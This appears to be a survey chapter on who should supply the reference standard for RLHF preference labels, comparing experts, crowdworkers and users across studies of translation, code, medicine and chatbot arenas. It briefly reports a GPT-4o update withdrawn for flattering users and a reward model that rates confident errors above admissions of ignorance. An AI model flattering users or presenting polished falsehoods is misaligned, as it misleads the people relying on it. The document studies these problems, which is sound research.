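The held-out labelers are a somewhat stronger check because they had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. In the main evaluation, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% when GPT-3's prompt included examples meant to make it follow instructions. These wide margins make it unlikely that a different group of labelers from the same firms would have preferred GPT-3. They are less informative about closer calls, such as whether a careful answer is better than a direct one.

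In its announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI suitably limited its conclusion from the two tests to the claim that the models had not "solely overfit" to the training labelers' preferences. It added that more work was needed on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

### Whose preferences the model follows

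Ouyang and colleagues begin their discussion "Who are we aligning to?" with the labelers, whose example answers and rankings trained the model. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The researchers kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with people working full-time, and acknowledged that the team did not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them.

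The researchers also name themselves as an influence on the labels. They wrote the instructions and answered labelers' questions about difficult cases in a chat room. As in the 2020 study, a labeler's choice on such a case may simply be the researcher's opinion.

Customers influenced the training through the prompts they wrote. For most of the project, OpenAI chose its customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, so the prompts leaned toward the interests of people in the company's network. A customer's interests may also differ from those of the people who use the customer's product. The paper gives the example of a company that wants its users to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which the users may not want.

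The researchers say their goal was to show that the method can fit a model to a particular group of people for a particular use, and they do not claim that any of these influences is "the right source of preferences". They consider it impossible to satisfy everyone at once, and suggest training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also questions averaging labelers' preferences, suggesting that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, it may be right to give more weight to labelers from that group. But most comparisons had only one label, to save money, so the data cannot show whether disagreements were related to labelers' group membership.

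The researchers also acknowledged a gap between the labelers and the people who wrote the prompts. The models were supposed to do what the user intended, but labelers could judge that intent only from the text of the prompt. For example, someone who asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career knows which ideas have already failed, but the labeler has to imagine a typical person with that problem and choose the list that would suit them. The instructions encouraged this by telling labelers to consider, in borderline cases, which response they would rather receive from an assistant helping with the task.

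Early in the project, the researchers had labelers mark whether a response was potentially harmful. They dropped this question because labelers lacked context and had to speculate too much about how the customer would use the response. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the response contained violent content or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. They made no similar change to the main preference ranking, which also depended on guessing what somebody else wanted. They also do not report asking any customers to rank the responses to their own prompts, so there is no measure of how often the labelers guessed correctly.

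## The case for domain experts as the standard

The main argument for using domain experts as the reference standard is that fluent answers can contain mistakes most labelers will miss. Telling labelers to skip subjects they don't know, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, offers little protection against such mistakes.

### The unseen error

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that removes the negative numbers from a list. The first response loops through the list, deleting each negative number it reaches. It includes comments, a friendly explanation and a worked example in which 4, −1, 7, −3 becomes 4, 7. The second response is one line of code, without explanation, that builds a new list from the numbers that are zero or higher.

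The first function has a bug. When it deletes a number, every later number moves up one place, so the loop skips the next one. In the worked example it skips the 7, which does no harm because the 7 should be kept anyway. But with 4, −1, −3, it deletes the −1, skips the −3 and returns 4, −3.

Many programmers know this bug and would spot it in seconds. A labeler who doesn't program will probably choose the response with an explanation over the one without. She could run the code, but it fails only on lists with two negative numbers in a row, so she would find the bug only if she thought to try such a list.

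Which of two functions works is a question of fact, not taste, but telling them apart usually takes some knowledge and some time. A labeler who misses the bug still has to choose, so she goes by what she can see, such as the explanation, the layout and the confident tone. When the wrong answer is more polished, she will tend to choose it.

In OpenAI's 2020 summarization study, majority votes brought labelers' judgments closer to the researchers', but voting helps only when a typical labeler is right more often than wrong. When most labelers would choose wrongly, adding more of them makes the result worse. If 30% of labelers would pick the working function, the majority of three independent labelers will pick it only 22% of the time, and the majority of five 16%.

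In Coyne's terms, the labeler here provides evidence about facts, and an expert's evidence is more reliable, whether or not the expert has better taste. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of voice assistants for self-diagnosis, similarly argues that patients lack the training to compare diagnoses and so have little basis for checking a recommendation. A crowdworker comparing two medical answers is in the same position.

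### Professional translators against the crowd

Translation researchers ran into the problem before RLHF became common. A translation's accuracy depends on its source text, and a rater who judges mainly whether a German sentence reads well will miss that it misstates the English. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warned that the studies supporting crowd ratings had used older, weaker systems, and that their findings might not hold for better ones.

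The largest test came a year later. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used data from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. It covered 1,418 segments of English news translated into German and 2,000 segments of Chinese news translated into English, with ten complete translations of each set. Human translators produced three of the German versions and two of the English ones.

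Crowdworkers and professional translators both rated each segment from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). A separate group of professionals used a slower method called MQM, highlighting every error and marking its type and severity. A major error added five points, most minor errors added one, and a completely garbled segment received 25, so lower MQM scores are better.

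| Translation | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Error points per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | |
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Free human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Worst machine | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| **Chinese to English** | | | |
| First human translation | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Second human translation | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
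| Machine the crowd rated highest | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
| Machine the professionals rated highest | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |

The crowd rated almost every translation about a 5. In German, they scored the best human translation only 0.20 higher than the best machine translation, while the professionals scored it 1.21 higher. In the Chinese set, the crowd ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh. Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation.

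The marked errors suggest that the crowd was missing problems with accuracy. The German machine translations lost 3.3 times as many points for accuracy as the two ordinary human translations did, but only 2.1 times as many for fluency. For Chinese, the ratios were 1.5 and 1.1. Machine and human translations therefore differed most in how well they matched the source, which is harder to check than fluency.

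The crowd's ratings of the free paraphrase show the same weakness. The writers had reworded an existing translation as much as they could, so the paraphrase was mostly correct but didn't follow the English closely. The crowd rated it below two of the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers favor literal translations because those are easier to rate.

Freitag and colleagues put more emphasis on the disagreement between WMT's official rankings and the rankings based on professionals' error marks. The two agreed only weakly for German and tended to run in opposite directions for Chinese. Many automatic metrics (programs that score translations) came closer to the professionals than the official human ratings did. But this is weaker evidence about expertise than the comparison on the shared 0–6 scale, because WMT used a different scale, its German raters included researchers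 and translators, and its Chinese-to-English raters compared each translation with another English version instead of the Chinese original.

Marking errors makes it less likely that professional translators are simply favoring the way professionals translate, because a rater has to point to the words that are wrong, although somebody has to decide what counts as an error. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) still cites the result as showing that expert ratings change the rankings, and adds that the cost of such ratings is a reason to use language models as judges.

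### Confident mistakes

Labelers also miss mistakes they could have found with a search engine. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited crowdworkers through the platform Prolific to judge news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most of them written by language models of the time.

In the first experiment, one group checked 900 responses for ten kinds of error, and another group rated the same responses for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though crowdworkers had noticed them.

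In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. The three researchers then carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses in which each group marked a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
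| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the responses became more assertive, crowdworkers marked fewer errors and the authors marked more. The authors' increase could be chance. If they divided the 300 responses evenly among the five styles, each of their rates comes from about 60 responses and has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The 22-point gap between the authors and crowdworkers on assertive responses is too large to attribute to chance.

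The authors were not specialists in the subjects of the responses. They knew what they were testing, and admit that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But they had time and a reason to be careful. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence per pair and typically made more than £13 an hour, which works out at under three minutes to check two responses for seven kinds of error. So this experiment supports the part of the argument about time but provides little evidence about specialist knowledge.

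Crowdworkers also mark errors incorrectly. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 errors that crowdworkers had marked in computer-generated text and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct, although the workers had passed a qualification task.

### Tests in science, code, law and medicine

Both of those studies used systems that are now far out of date. Direct tests on newer models are scarce. Most of the recent studies either compare experts with laypeople on a related task or ask the two groups different questions.

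GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, provides the clearest evidence that knowledge matters independently of time spent. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with a PhD in the relevant field, or working toward one, answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting questions that they later recognized as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, despite averaging more than half an hour per question with full access to the web. Guessing would give 25%. Corrected for guessing as in kappa, the experts' score is 0.53 and the outsiders' is 0.12.

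However, specialists wrote these questions to be hard to answer with a web search, so the gap between experts and outsiders is probably close to the largest we could expect. Answering a question is also harder than choosing between two answers. And experts still get a quarter to a third of such questions wrong, so they are a fallible standard, though a much better one than outsiders.

The available evidence on code measures how well experts judge it but doesn't compare them with non-experts. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) had 18 software developers compare pairs of code samples. A majority vote of three developers identified the correct sample in 84.9% of the tasks about correctness. These tasks took an average of 6.8 minutes each, which is more time than Hosking's crowdworkers had. The developers did worse on security, where they called 73.9% of the pairs equally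 secure.

Experts may also see an error and choose the faulty answer anyway. *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) reports 300 judgements in which developers compared ChatGPT's answers with answers from Stack Overflow, a programming Q&A site. They preferred ChatGPT's in 203. Their preferences correlated only weakly (0.26) with their own ratings of whether ChatGPT's answers were correct. To use experts' knowledge, people collecting preference labels may have to ask which answer is correct as well as which is better.

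Legal training seems to affect what people notice. In a small test for *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other undergraduates read the facts of real civil cases for two minutes each, then described them from memory to a legal assistant. In descriptions of similar length, the law students included 86.6% of the details experts considered key, and the others included 68.1%. A labeler who misses a key fact in a case is unlikely to penalize a response for missing it.

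*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes a comparable gap between an examining committee and a language model, GPT-4o, that marked the same written answers to a Polish legal examination. They gave similar marks for style and language, but the model largely overlooked the weaknesses in legal reasoning that the committee found, even though it had been given the correct analysis. Because GPT-4o is not a layperson, the comparison only illustrates how a judge can assess style well but miss problems of substance.

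The medical results are mixed. In one experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions like those patients ask. With ChatGPT, the answers that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand, which would count against them in lay preference labels. With Gemini, laypeople placed more trust in the answers that physicians found more accurate. Both patterns are weak evidence because the groups were small and rated different qualities.

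*Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), on AI advice about type 2 diabetes, also reports that patients tended to trust answers that seemed helpful and responsive, while physicians looked at clinical accuracy and safety warnings. But the patients did not rate the same answers as the physicians, so we can't tell how many errors the patients would have missed.

Polished answers can mislead physicians too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions and then saw a language model's advice. When their first answer was correct and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. A developer who hires physicians to catch errors therefore also has to give them time to check the citations.

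### How developers recruit specialists

Developers now buy labels from specialists as well as from general workers. According to Lambert, teams have to book specialists weeks in advance for high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding. He reports that as of 2026 no developer had released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how the data were collected, and that the largest recent public human datasets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series.

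*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents the latest of these in unusual detail. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions labeled pairs of responses that 17 models gave to real users' prompts. Scale AI supplied the labelers for all but the multilingual prompts, for which NVIDIA used Translated, a translation company.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Requirement beyond the general one | Weighted kappa |
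|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | 0.896 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | A degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

Three to five people judged each pair independently. They chose among six options, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, or said that neither was valid. They explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but could not use language models.

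The kappas are not comparable with the 0.46 from OpenAI's 2020 study, although they look far higher. Wang and colleagues kept only the three labels on each pair that agreed best, and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. They also used a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. It falls only a little when two labelers choose opposite responses, if each calls theirs slightly better. Pairs like this passed the filter, and the researchers excluded a pair from reward model training if its labels averaged to a tie.

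The specialists in science and code agreed with one another about as often as the general labelers did. Their prompts may have been harder, so this doesn't show that their expertise was wasted. To measure what it added, general labelers would have had to judge some of the specialists' pairs, and Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. They do point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists despite having the strongest models. This is evidence that these companies believe specialists are useful, and perhaps that their private data support that belief.

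HelpSteer3-Preference also leaves out some of the subjects where an error that labelers miss could do the most harm. Labelers had instructions to flag and skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset contains no labels from physicians on medical questions or lawyers on legal ones.

### Pay, time and instructions

A critic could accept that all these gaps exist but deny that knowledge causes them. Experts usually earn more, take longer and get more guidance than crowdworkers, and a crowdworker given the same pay, time and guidance might do just as well. Crowdwork can also be poor for reasons unrelated to expertise. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on ratings, with pilot studies, screened workers and a bonus for passing an attention check, yet only 24% of the workers passed the check, which was designed to be simple and visible.

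Freitag and colleagues gave both groups the same 0–6 scale, which controlled part of the instructions, but they did not equalize pay. They also collected one crowd rating per segment and three professional ones. Having fewer ratings makes the crowd's averages noisier but would not by itself push them all toward 5. Inattention could, because a worker who gives a 5 to anything readable produces the same flat scores as one who reads carefully and misses the errors. Hosking and colleagues controlled neither pay nor time.

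GPQA is the best evidence against the part of the objection about time, because non-experts scored only nine percentage points above random guessing after half an hour of searching. *LexPilot* gave both groups the same task and the same two minutes, and all the participants were undergraduates, but there were only 16. NVIDIA's dataset can't be used to answer the objection, because its specialists and general labelers judged different prompts and Scale AI sets pay partly by expertise.

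*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared experts and non-experts at deciding whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Prolific workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, and other Prolific workers 69.0%. A local group of students with relevant training reached 80.8%, even though English was their second language. The researchers suspect that Prolific's question about expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. If so, the students' knowledge would explain their lead, but the figures would fit equally well if the students had simply taken more care than strangers on a platform. Either way, developers may gain nothing by relying on workers' own claims to be experts.

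A proper test would give experts and non-experts the same pairs, in which one response has a known error, and pay both groups equally. Half of each group would have three minutes per pair and half would have thirty. If the non-experts caught up with the experts when they had thirty minutes, developers could buy more of their time instead of hiring specialists. The 2020 summarization study suggests extra time might be enough for summaries. Its trained labelers matched researchers well without special knowledge, and the post contained everything they needed to check a summary. Extra time is less likely to be enough for the Python function, where a labeler has to know what to look for.

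### Where the argument stops

If the bug were fixed and both functions worked, the labeler would have to choose between a commented function with an explanation and a bare line of code. A professional programmer may prefer the single line. But the person who asked may be a beginner who needs the explanation, and the programmer's training doesn't make her a better judge of that.

Many programming choices have no single right answer. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) separates preferences with an objectively verifiable best answer, such as correctness and security, from those without one, such as conciseness and simplicity. In the survey for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), programmers choose among five answers about whether they would sacrifice computing resources for readable code or the reverse, and none of the answers is wrong. NVIDIA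 told its code labelers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, so their labels mix the two kinds of judgement.

The same is true of tone, length and emphasis in other subjects. A physician can judge whether a dose is wrong, but it is partly for patients to judge whether a frightened patient should read the reassurance or the statistics first. The translators in Freitag's study could mark a purely subjective objection as "neutral", which took no points off the translation's score. Preference labels have no such category, so a physician who picks the shorter of two correct answers produces the same label as one who rejects an answer because it gives a dangerous dose.

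## The case for crowdworkers and users as the standard

People defend using crowdworkers' and users' labels as the standard on two separate grounds. The first is that several ordinary people's labels, combined, may be right as often as an expert's and cost less. The second is that models are supposed to serve ordinary people, so their preferences are the target, and an expert who prefers something else is wrong about that target. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other, because if ordinary people's preferences are the target, it hardly matters whether they match an expert's.

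### Condorcet's reasoning

The accuracy argument goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three labelers each pick the better of two responses 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three will be right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and exactly two will be right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 89.6%. With five labelers, it is 94.2%. If an expert is right 90% of the time and charges more than three times as much per label, three crowdworkers provide nearly the same accuracy for less money.

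Weaker labelers gain less from voting. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. If each is right less than 50% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, as with the labelers who couldn't spot the bug in the Python function.

The arithmetic also depends on labelers making mistakes independently, so that one labeler's mistake on a pair doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose each labeler is still right 80% of the time overall, but one pair in ten contains a fluent falsehood that fools everybody. Each labeler is then right on 89% of the other pairs. A majority of three is now right on 87% of all pairs, and no number of labelers can get past 90%. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) proves that positive correlation between votes lowers a jury's accuracy, and that enlarging such a jury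 can make it less accurate until it reaches a certain size.

Developers create some of this correlation. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. Training labelers is a plausible example. Shared instructions and feedback should make each labeler more accurate, but a mistake in the instructions then affects all of them, as OpenAI suspected had happened with its advice to reward "epistemic humility". In the 2020 summarization study, pooling three labels raised agreement with a researcher from 72% to 77%. Three independent labelers who are each right 72% of the time would reach 81%, although the researchers' inconsistency also limited the gain.

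Condorcet's theorem assumes there is a right answer for the majority to find. In a chapter that shares the working paper's title, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. When two summaries are both acceptable, a vote shows only which one is more popular.

### Four workers for one expert

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) ran an early test of pooled labels in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* They paid Mechanical Turk workers to do five language tasks that already had expert labels, and collected ten labels for every item. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative each was overall. The 7,000 ratings for this task cost two dollars in total.

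Six experts had rated the same headlines, and Snow and colleagues compared each expert with the average of the other five, then compared the workers with the same groups of five. A single expert's ratings correlated at 0.60 on average with the other experts' ratings, while a single worker's correlated at 0.43. It took four workers to match one expert on average across the seven ratings. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and ten workers still fell slightly short on fear.

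In another task, workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and decided whether it meant the head of a company, the head of a foreign country or the president of the United States. The majority of ten workers differed from the expert label on only one passage, which was about an Egyptian president who planned to visit Libya. The expert label wrongly identified him as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers rejected that label.

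Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they thought non-experts could learn easily. Most readers can tell that a headline is angry, for example, so these tasks rarely lead most workers to the same wrong answer. The results are good evidence that pooling labels removes errors caused by carelessness and individual quirks, but not that it can replace knowledge the workers lack.

The researchers also tried giving more weight to the votes of more accurate workers. In the simplest version of their method, a worker who is right with probability a gets a vote of weight log(a / (1 − a)). A worker who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, enough to outvote three workers who are right 60% of the time and get 0.41 each. A worker who guesses gets zero, and the votes of a worker who is usually wrong count against the label they chose. A fuller version, which also tracked the kinds of mistakes each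 worker made, raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another and 3.4 points on putting events in order. However, the researchers needed some items with expert labels to estimate the weights, so experts were still the standard for deciding which crowdworkers to trust.

### Arena votes and careful readers

The developers of Arena, a site where users vote between two models' responses, ran a similar check on preference labels when the site was still called Chatbot Arena. Users write their own prompts and can also vote that "both are bad". They see the models' names only after voting, so they cannot judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena had collected more than 3 million votes.

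*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sampled 160 contests in which OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo faced one of two weaker models. Two experts judged the same responses without knowing which model had written each one. They checked facts with a search engine and took an average of three to five minutes per contest.

| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement rate** | | |
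| Users and first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Users and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| **GPT-4-Turbo's win rate** | | |
| According to users | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| According to first expert | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| According to second expert | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They estimate that users agreed with experts 5 to 10 points less often than experts agreed with each other, and attribute the gap mostly to users making mistakes and overlooking factual errors. That estimate is fair as an average over both opponents, but the results for each were very different. Against Llama, the gap was 12 to 17 points. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the second expert agreed with users more often than with the first expert.

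The agreement rates are also less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo was much better than the other models. Someone who always chose its response would have matched the first expert on roughly 89% of the Llama contests, while the users matched that expert on 73%. If the users and the expert had each favored GPT-4-Turbo at their actual rates but otherwise chosen at random, they would have agreed about 75% of the time. So the users' votes seem almost useless for predicting which contests this expert thought Llama had won. The users did agree with the second expert more often than chance would predict, by about 5 points in the Llama contests and 12 in the GPT-3.5-Turbo contests. These calculations are rough, since the paper doesn't explain how it counted ties.

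This matters less for a leaderboard than for training. Users and experts agreed on which model was stronger, although users saw a smaller difference, much as the crowd did with human and machine translations. But a developer who trains on the votes also needs them to be right when the weaker model gave the better response.

The experts were graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, and nobody matched them to prompts by subject, so the check mostly compares quick readers with careful ones. It also doesn't test pooled labels, because each contest had only one user's vote. Chiang and colleagues expect that most of their voters are hobbyists and researchers, whose tastes may differ from those of other users.

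Some of the disagreements may not have been mistakes by anyone. Chiang and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the name for plants' alternation between two forms. GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct option, while Llama also explained the terms and why the other options were wrong. A student checking a quiz might want the short response, while a student revising for an exam might want the long one. The user knows why they asked, but the expert has to guess, so if they disagree here, it makes little sense to treat the expert as right.

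### Letting workers define "helpful"

Anthropic came close to adopting this view in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). The paper's stated goal was to test the training method, "not to define or prescribe" what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, and for the most part the researchers let crowdworkers interpret both words as they saw fit.

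Workers talked with a model about any task it could do in text. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate task they tried to provoke harmful responses, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful of the two. The first task produced about 118,000 comparisons and the second about 44,000. These counts exclude comparisons for which a worker marked the weakest possible preference.

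For "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant" (2022), Anthropic recruited workers mainly through Mechanical Turk, where roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. It read those people's conversations and kept the workers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, on the theory that people who write well and ask interesting questions are also better judges of responses. It banned a few people whose data were very poor but did not filter anyone by agreement. For InstructGPT, by contrast, OpenAI was less likely to hire candidates who ranked responses differently from its researchers.

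Bai and colleagues hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as cost-effective as a smaller dataset with more checking and filtering. When they later compared labels on about 320 examples, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, a kappa of 0.26, compared with 0.46 in OpenAI's 2020 study.

The researchers called this agreement poor but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. An open conversation probably also leaves more room for taste than a summary does. Low agreement is hard to count as a failure when the workers were free to define the terms, since a worker who likes longer responses than the researchers do hasn't disobeyed an instruction.

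The researchers' largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, matched the researchers' own choices slightly more often than the workers did. This favors the researchers' bet, since we would expect it if some of the workers' disagreement was random error that canceled out in training. But the difference was small, and with 320 examples it could be chance.

The bet on diversity is harder to assess because the crowd was narrow. A small group produced most of the data, and the Mechanical Turk workers were all based in the United States. The researchers had tried workers from other countries but judged their data considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. They may also have dropped workers whose idea of an interesting conversation differed from their own.

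Bai and colleagues never say whether crowdworkers were supposed to discover which response was better or to decide it. Coyne reads the paper as treating labels as evidence, because the researchers picked workers for the quality of their thinking. If labels are evidence about facts, Coyne argues, agreement rates are informative and majority votes are defensible. If they are evidence about what a community prefers, neither agreement rates nor an answer key is appropriate, and developers should record the share of people who prefer each response. A majority vote of three people is a poor substitute for that share, because if 60% of users prefer one response, a random panel of three will still choose the other response 35% of the time.

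Anthropic changed its approach to harmlessness in *Constitutional AI* (2022), published eight months later. It trained its starting models on human labels for helpfulness only, then had a language model judge harmlessness by applying written principles. As Coyne notes, the designers chose those principles, so their judgement of harmlessness replaced the crowdworkers'.

### The person who asked

If the user's preference is the target, the best label should come from the person who made the request. Search engine developers, for example, need labels that show whether a page is useful for a query. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) take the searcher's own judgement as the reference standard. They score everyone else, including staff at their own employer, Microsoft, on how well they predict that judgement.

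Microsoft collects these labels for its search engine, Bing, from employees and contractors during their ordinary searches and from members of the public. Searchers mark results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time of the search. When Thomas and colleagues ran their tests, they had about 2.5 million pairs in which a searcher preferred one result to another.

| Labeler | Accuracy compared with typical crowdworkers | Cost compared with typical crowdworkers |
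|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees, mainly specialists in measuring search quality | +24% | 8 times |
| Best crowdworkers, with training and close supervision | +19% | 5 times |
| GPT-4 | +28% | One twentieth |

The employees' expertise helped them predict what searchers wanted, but they could still be wrong. Without the searchers' own labels, Microsoft could have seen that GPT-4 and the employees disagreed, but not which of them was closer to what searchers wanted.

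Thomas and colleagues also explain why a larger crowd can't replace the searcher. For example, someone who types the name of an airline may want to reach the airline's website. If crowdworkers don't realize this and rate news stories about the airline higher, they will repeat the mistake when asked for more labels.

Developers of language models can rarely collect labels like these for training. Thomas and colleagues say that judgements from real searchers are hard to collect at scale, and language models raise other difficulties. A user who wanted one answer has to read at least two, which may be long. Developers also need comparisons of responses that did not exist when the user asked. OpenAI's summarization team, for example, kept collecting labels on the outputs of newly trained models, long after the Reddit posts were written. Some prompts also contain private matters that users may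 not agree to share. So developers tend to take real users' prompts and ask somebody else to judge the responses, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT and NVIDIA for HelpSteer3.

Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the requests whose responses they judged, so they knew what they had meant. But they wrote them for pay, and a worker who asks how to deal with a difficult landlord may not have one. In that case, her label records only whether the advice looked good, because she never finds out whether it works.

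### When users prefer the wrong answer

Even the person who asked the question can choose the worse response. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking them. A majority vote would not have removed this error, because the workers who don't click all make the same mistake.

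The reward model showed a similar weakness on a set of comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In 86% of the comparisons, it chose the response the researchers considered better. In its three most confident errors, it scored a thorough but misleading response above one that admitted ignorance. The worst case was a question about how American presidential elections work. One response said it didn't know and suggested Google. The other explained the Electoral College fluently but said there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 of them, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270.

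The example is less clear-cut than the researchers' answer key implies. The flawed explanation gets the basic mechanism right, and some users might reasonably prefer it to no explanation. But they can only choose sensibly if they know which parts are wrong.

A defender of the user's standard can therefore define it as the response a user would choose after learning about the errors. Users still decide length, tone and emphasis, while experts supply the facts. Under this definition, a user's actual vote is sometimes a poor guide to what that user would choose if informed. Thomas and colleagues accept that distracting captions and unreliable results can sway searchers. They review every query and page in their collection, but acknowledge that this only adds another person who can make mistakes.

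Flattery is a harder case, because a user may know that a response is flattering and still prefer it. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please. A user who enjoys hearing that her business plan is brilliant may still choose that response after an expert has listed the plan's faults. Anyone who thinks the model should give her the criticism anyway is using somebody's view of what is good for her as the standard, rather than her preferences.

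## The case that no single group's label is the standard

Experts, crowdworkers and users may all know the relevant facts and still choose different responses. Suppose a physician and a patient compare 100 pairs of answers about blood tests, and every answer is correct. The physician tends to choose answers that give the normal ranges, the patient tends to choose answers that explain what to do next, and they disagree on 30 pairs. If the developer uses one person's labels as the reference standard, the other person has a 30% error rate, so the developer's choice determines who is counted as wrong.

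Some researchers conclude that neither expert nor crowdworker labels should be the standard. When several responses are acceptable, people weigh the same qualities differently, and scoring one group against the other counts these differences in judgement as errors. It is difficult, however, to distinguish them from actual mistakes.

### Medical sentences with two readings

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made this argument before preference labels were common. They had asked people to mark how two highlighted terms were related in sentences from medical texts. One sentence reported that gadolinium agents, given to patients with severe kidney failure, show signs of the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some people marked the relation as "cause" and others as "side effect". Under the official definitions, a cause is sufficient to produce its effect, while a drug only might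 produce a side effect. But most experts could not tell which relation the sentence expressed, and Aroyo and Welty concluded that the correct label was a matter of opinion.

Aroyo and Welty also argued that disagreement carries information. Everyone agreed about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. People disagreed about another sentence, which says that DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War. Their disagreement shows that the second sentence is unclear, and a single label would hide this. Aroyo and Welty therefore recommended keeping the count for every option. In their experiments, the proportions stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence.

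"Truth Is a Lie: Crowd Truth and the Seven Myths of Human Annotation" lists "Experts are better" among its seven myths, but its evidence on this point is mixed. Across twelve medical relations, crowdworkers averaged 81% accuracy and medical experts 79%. The crowd's lead comes from one vague relation, "associated with", on which the crowd scored 87% and the experts 31%. Without it, the experts lead by 84% to 80%. Two other summary scores in the same table, headed "rank" and "top", favor the experts by far more (98% to 73%, and 100% to 74%). Any accuracy score also needs an answer key, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that there is no single truth.

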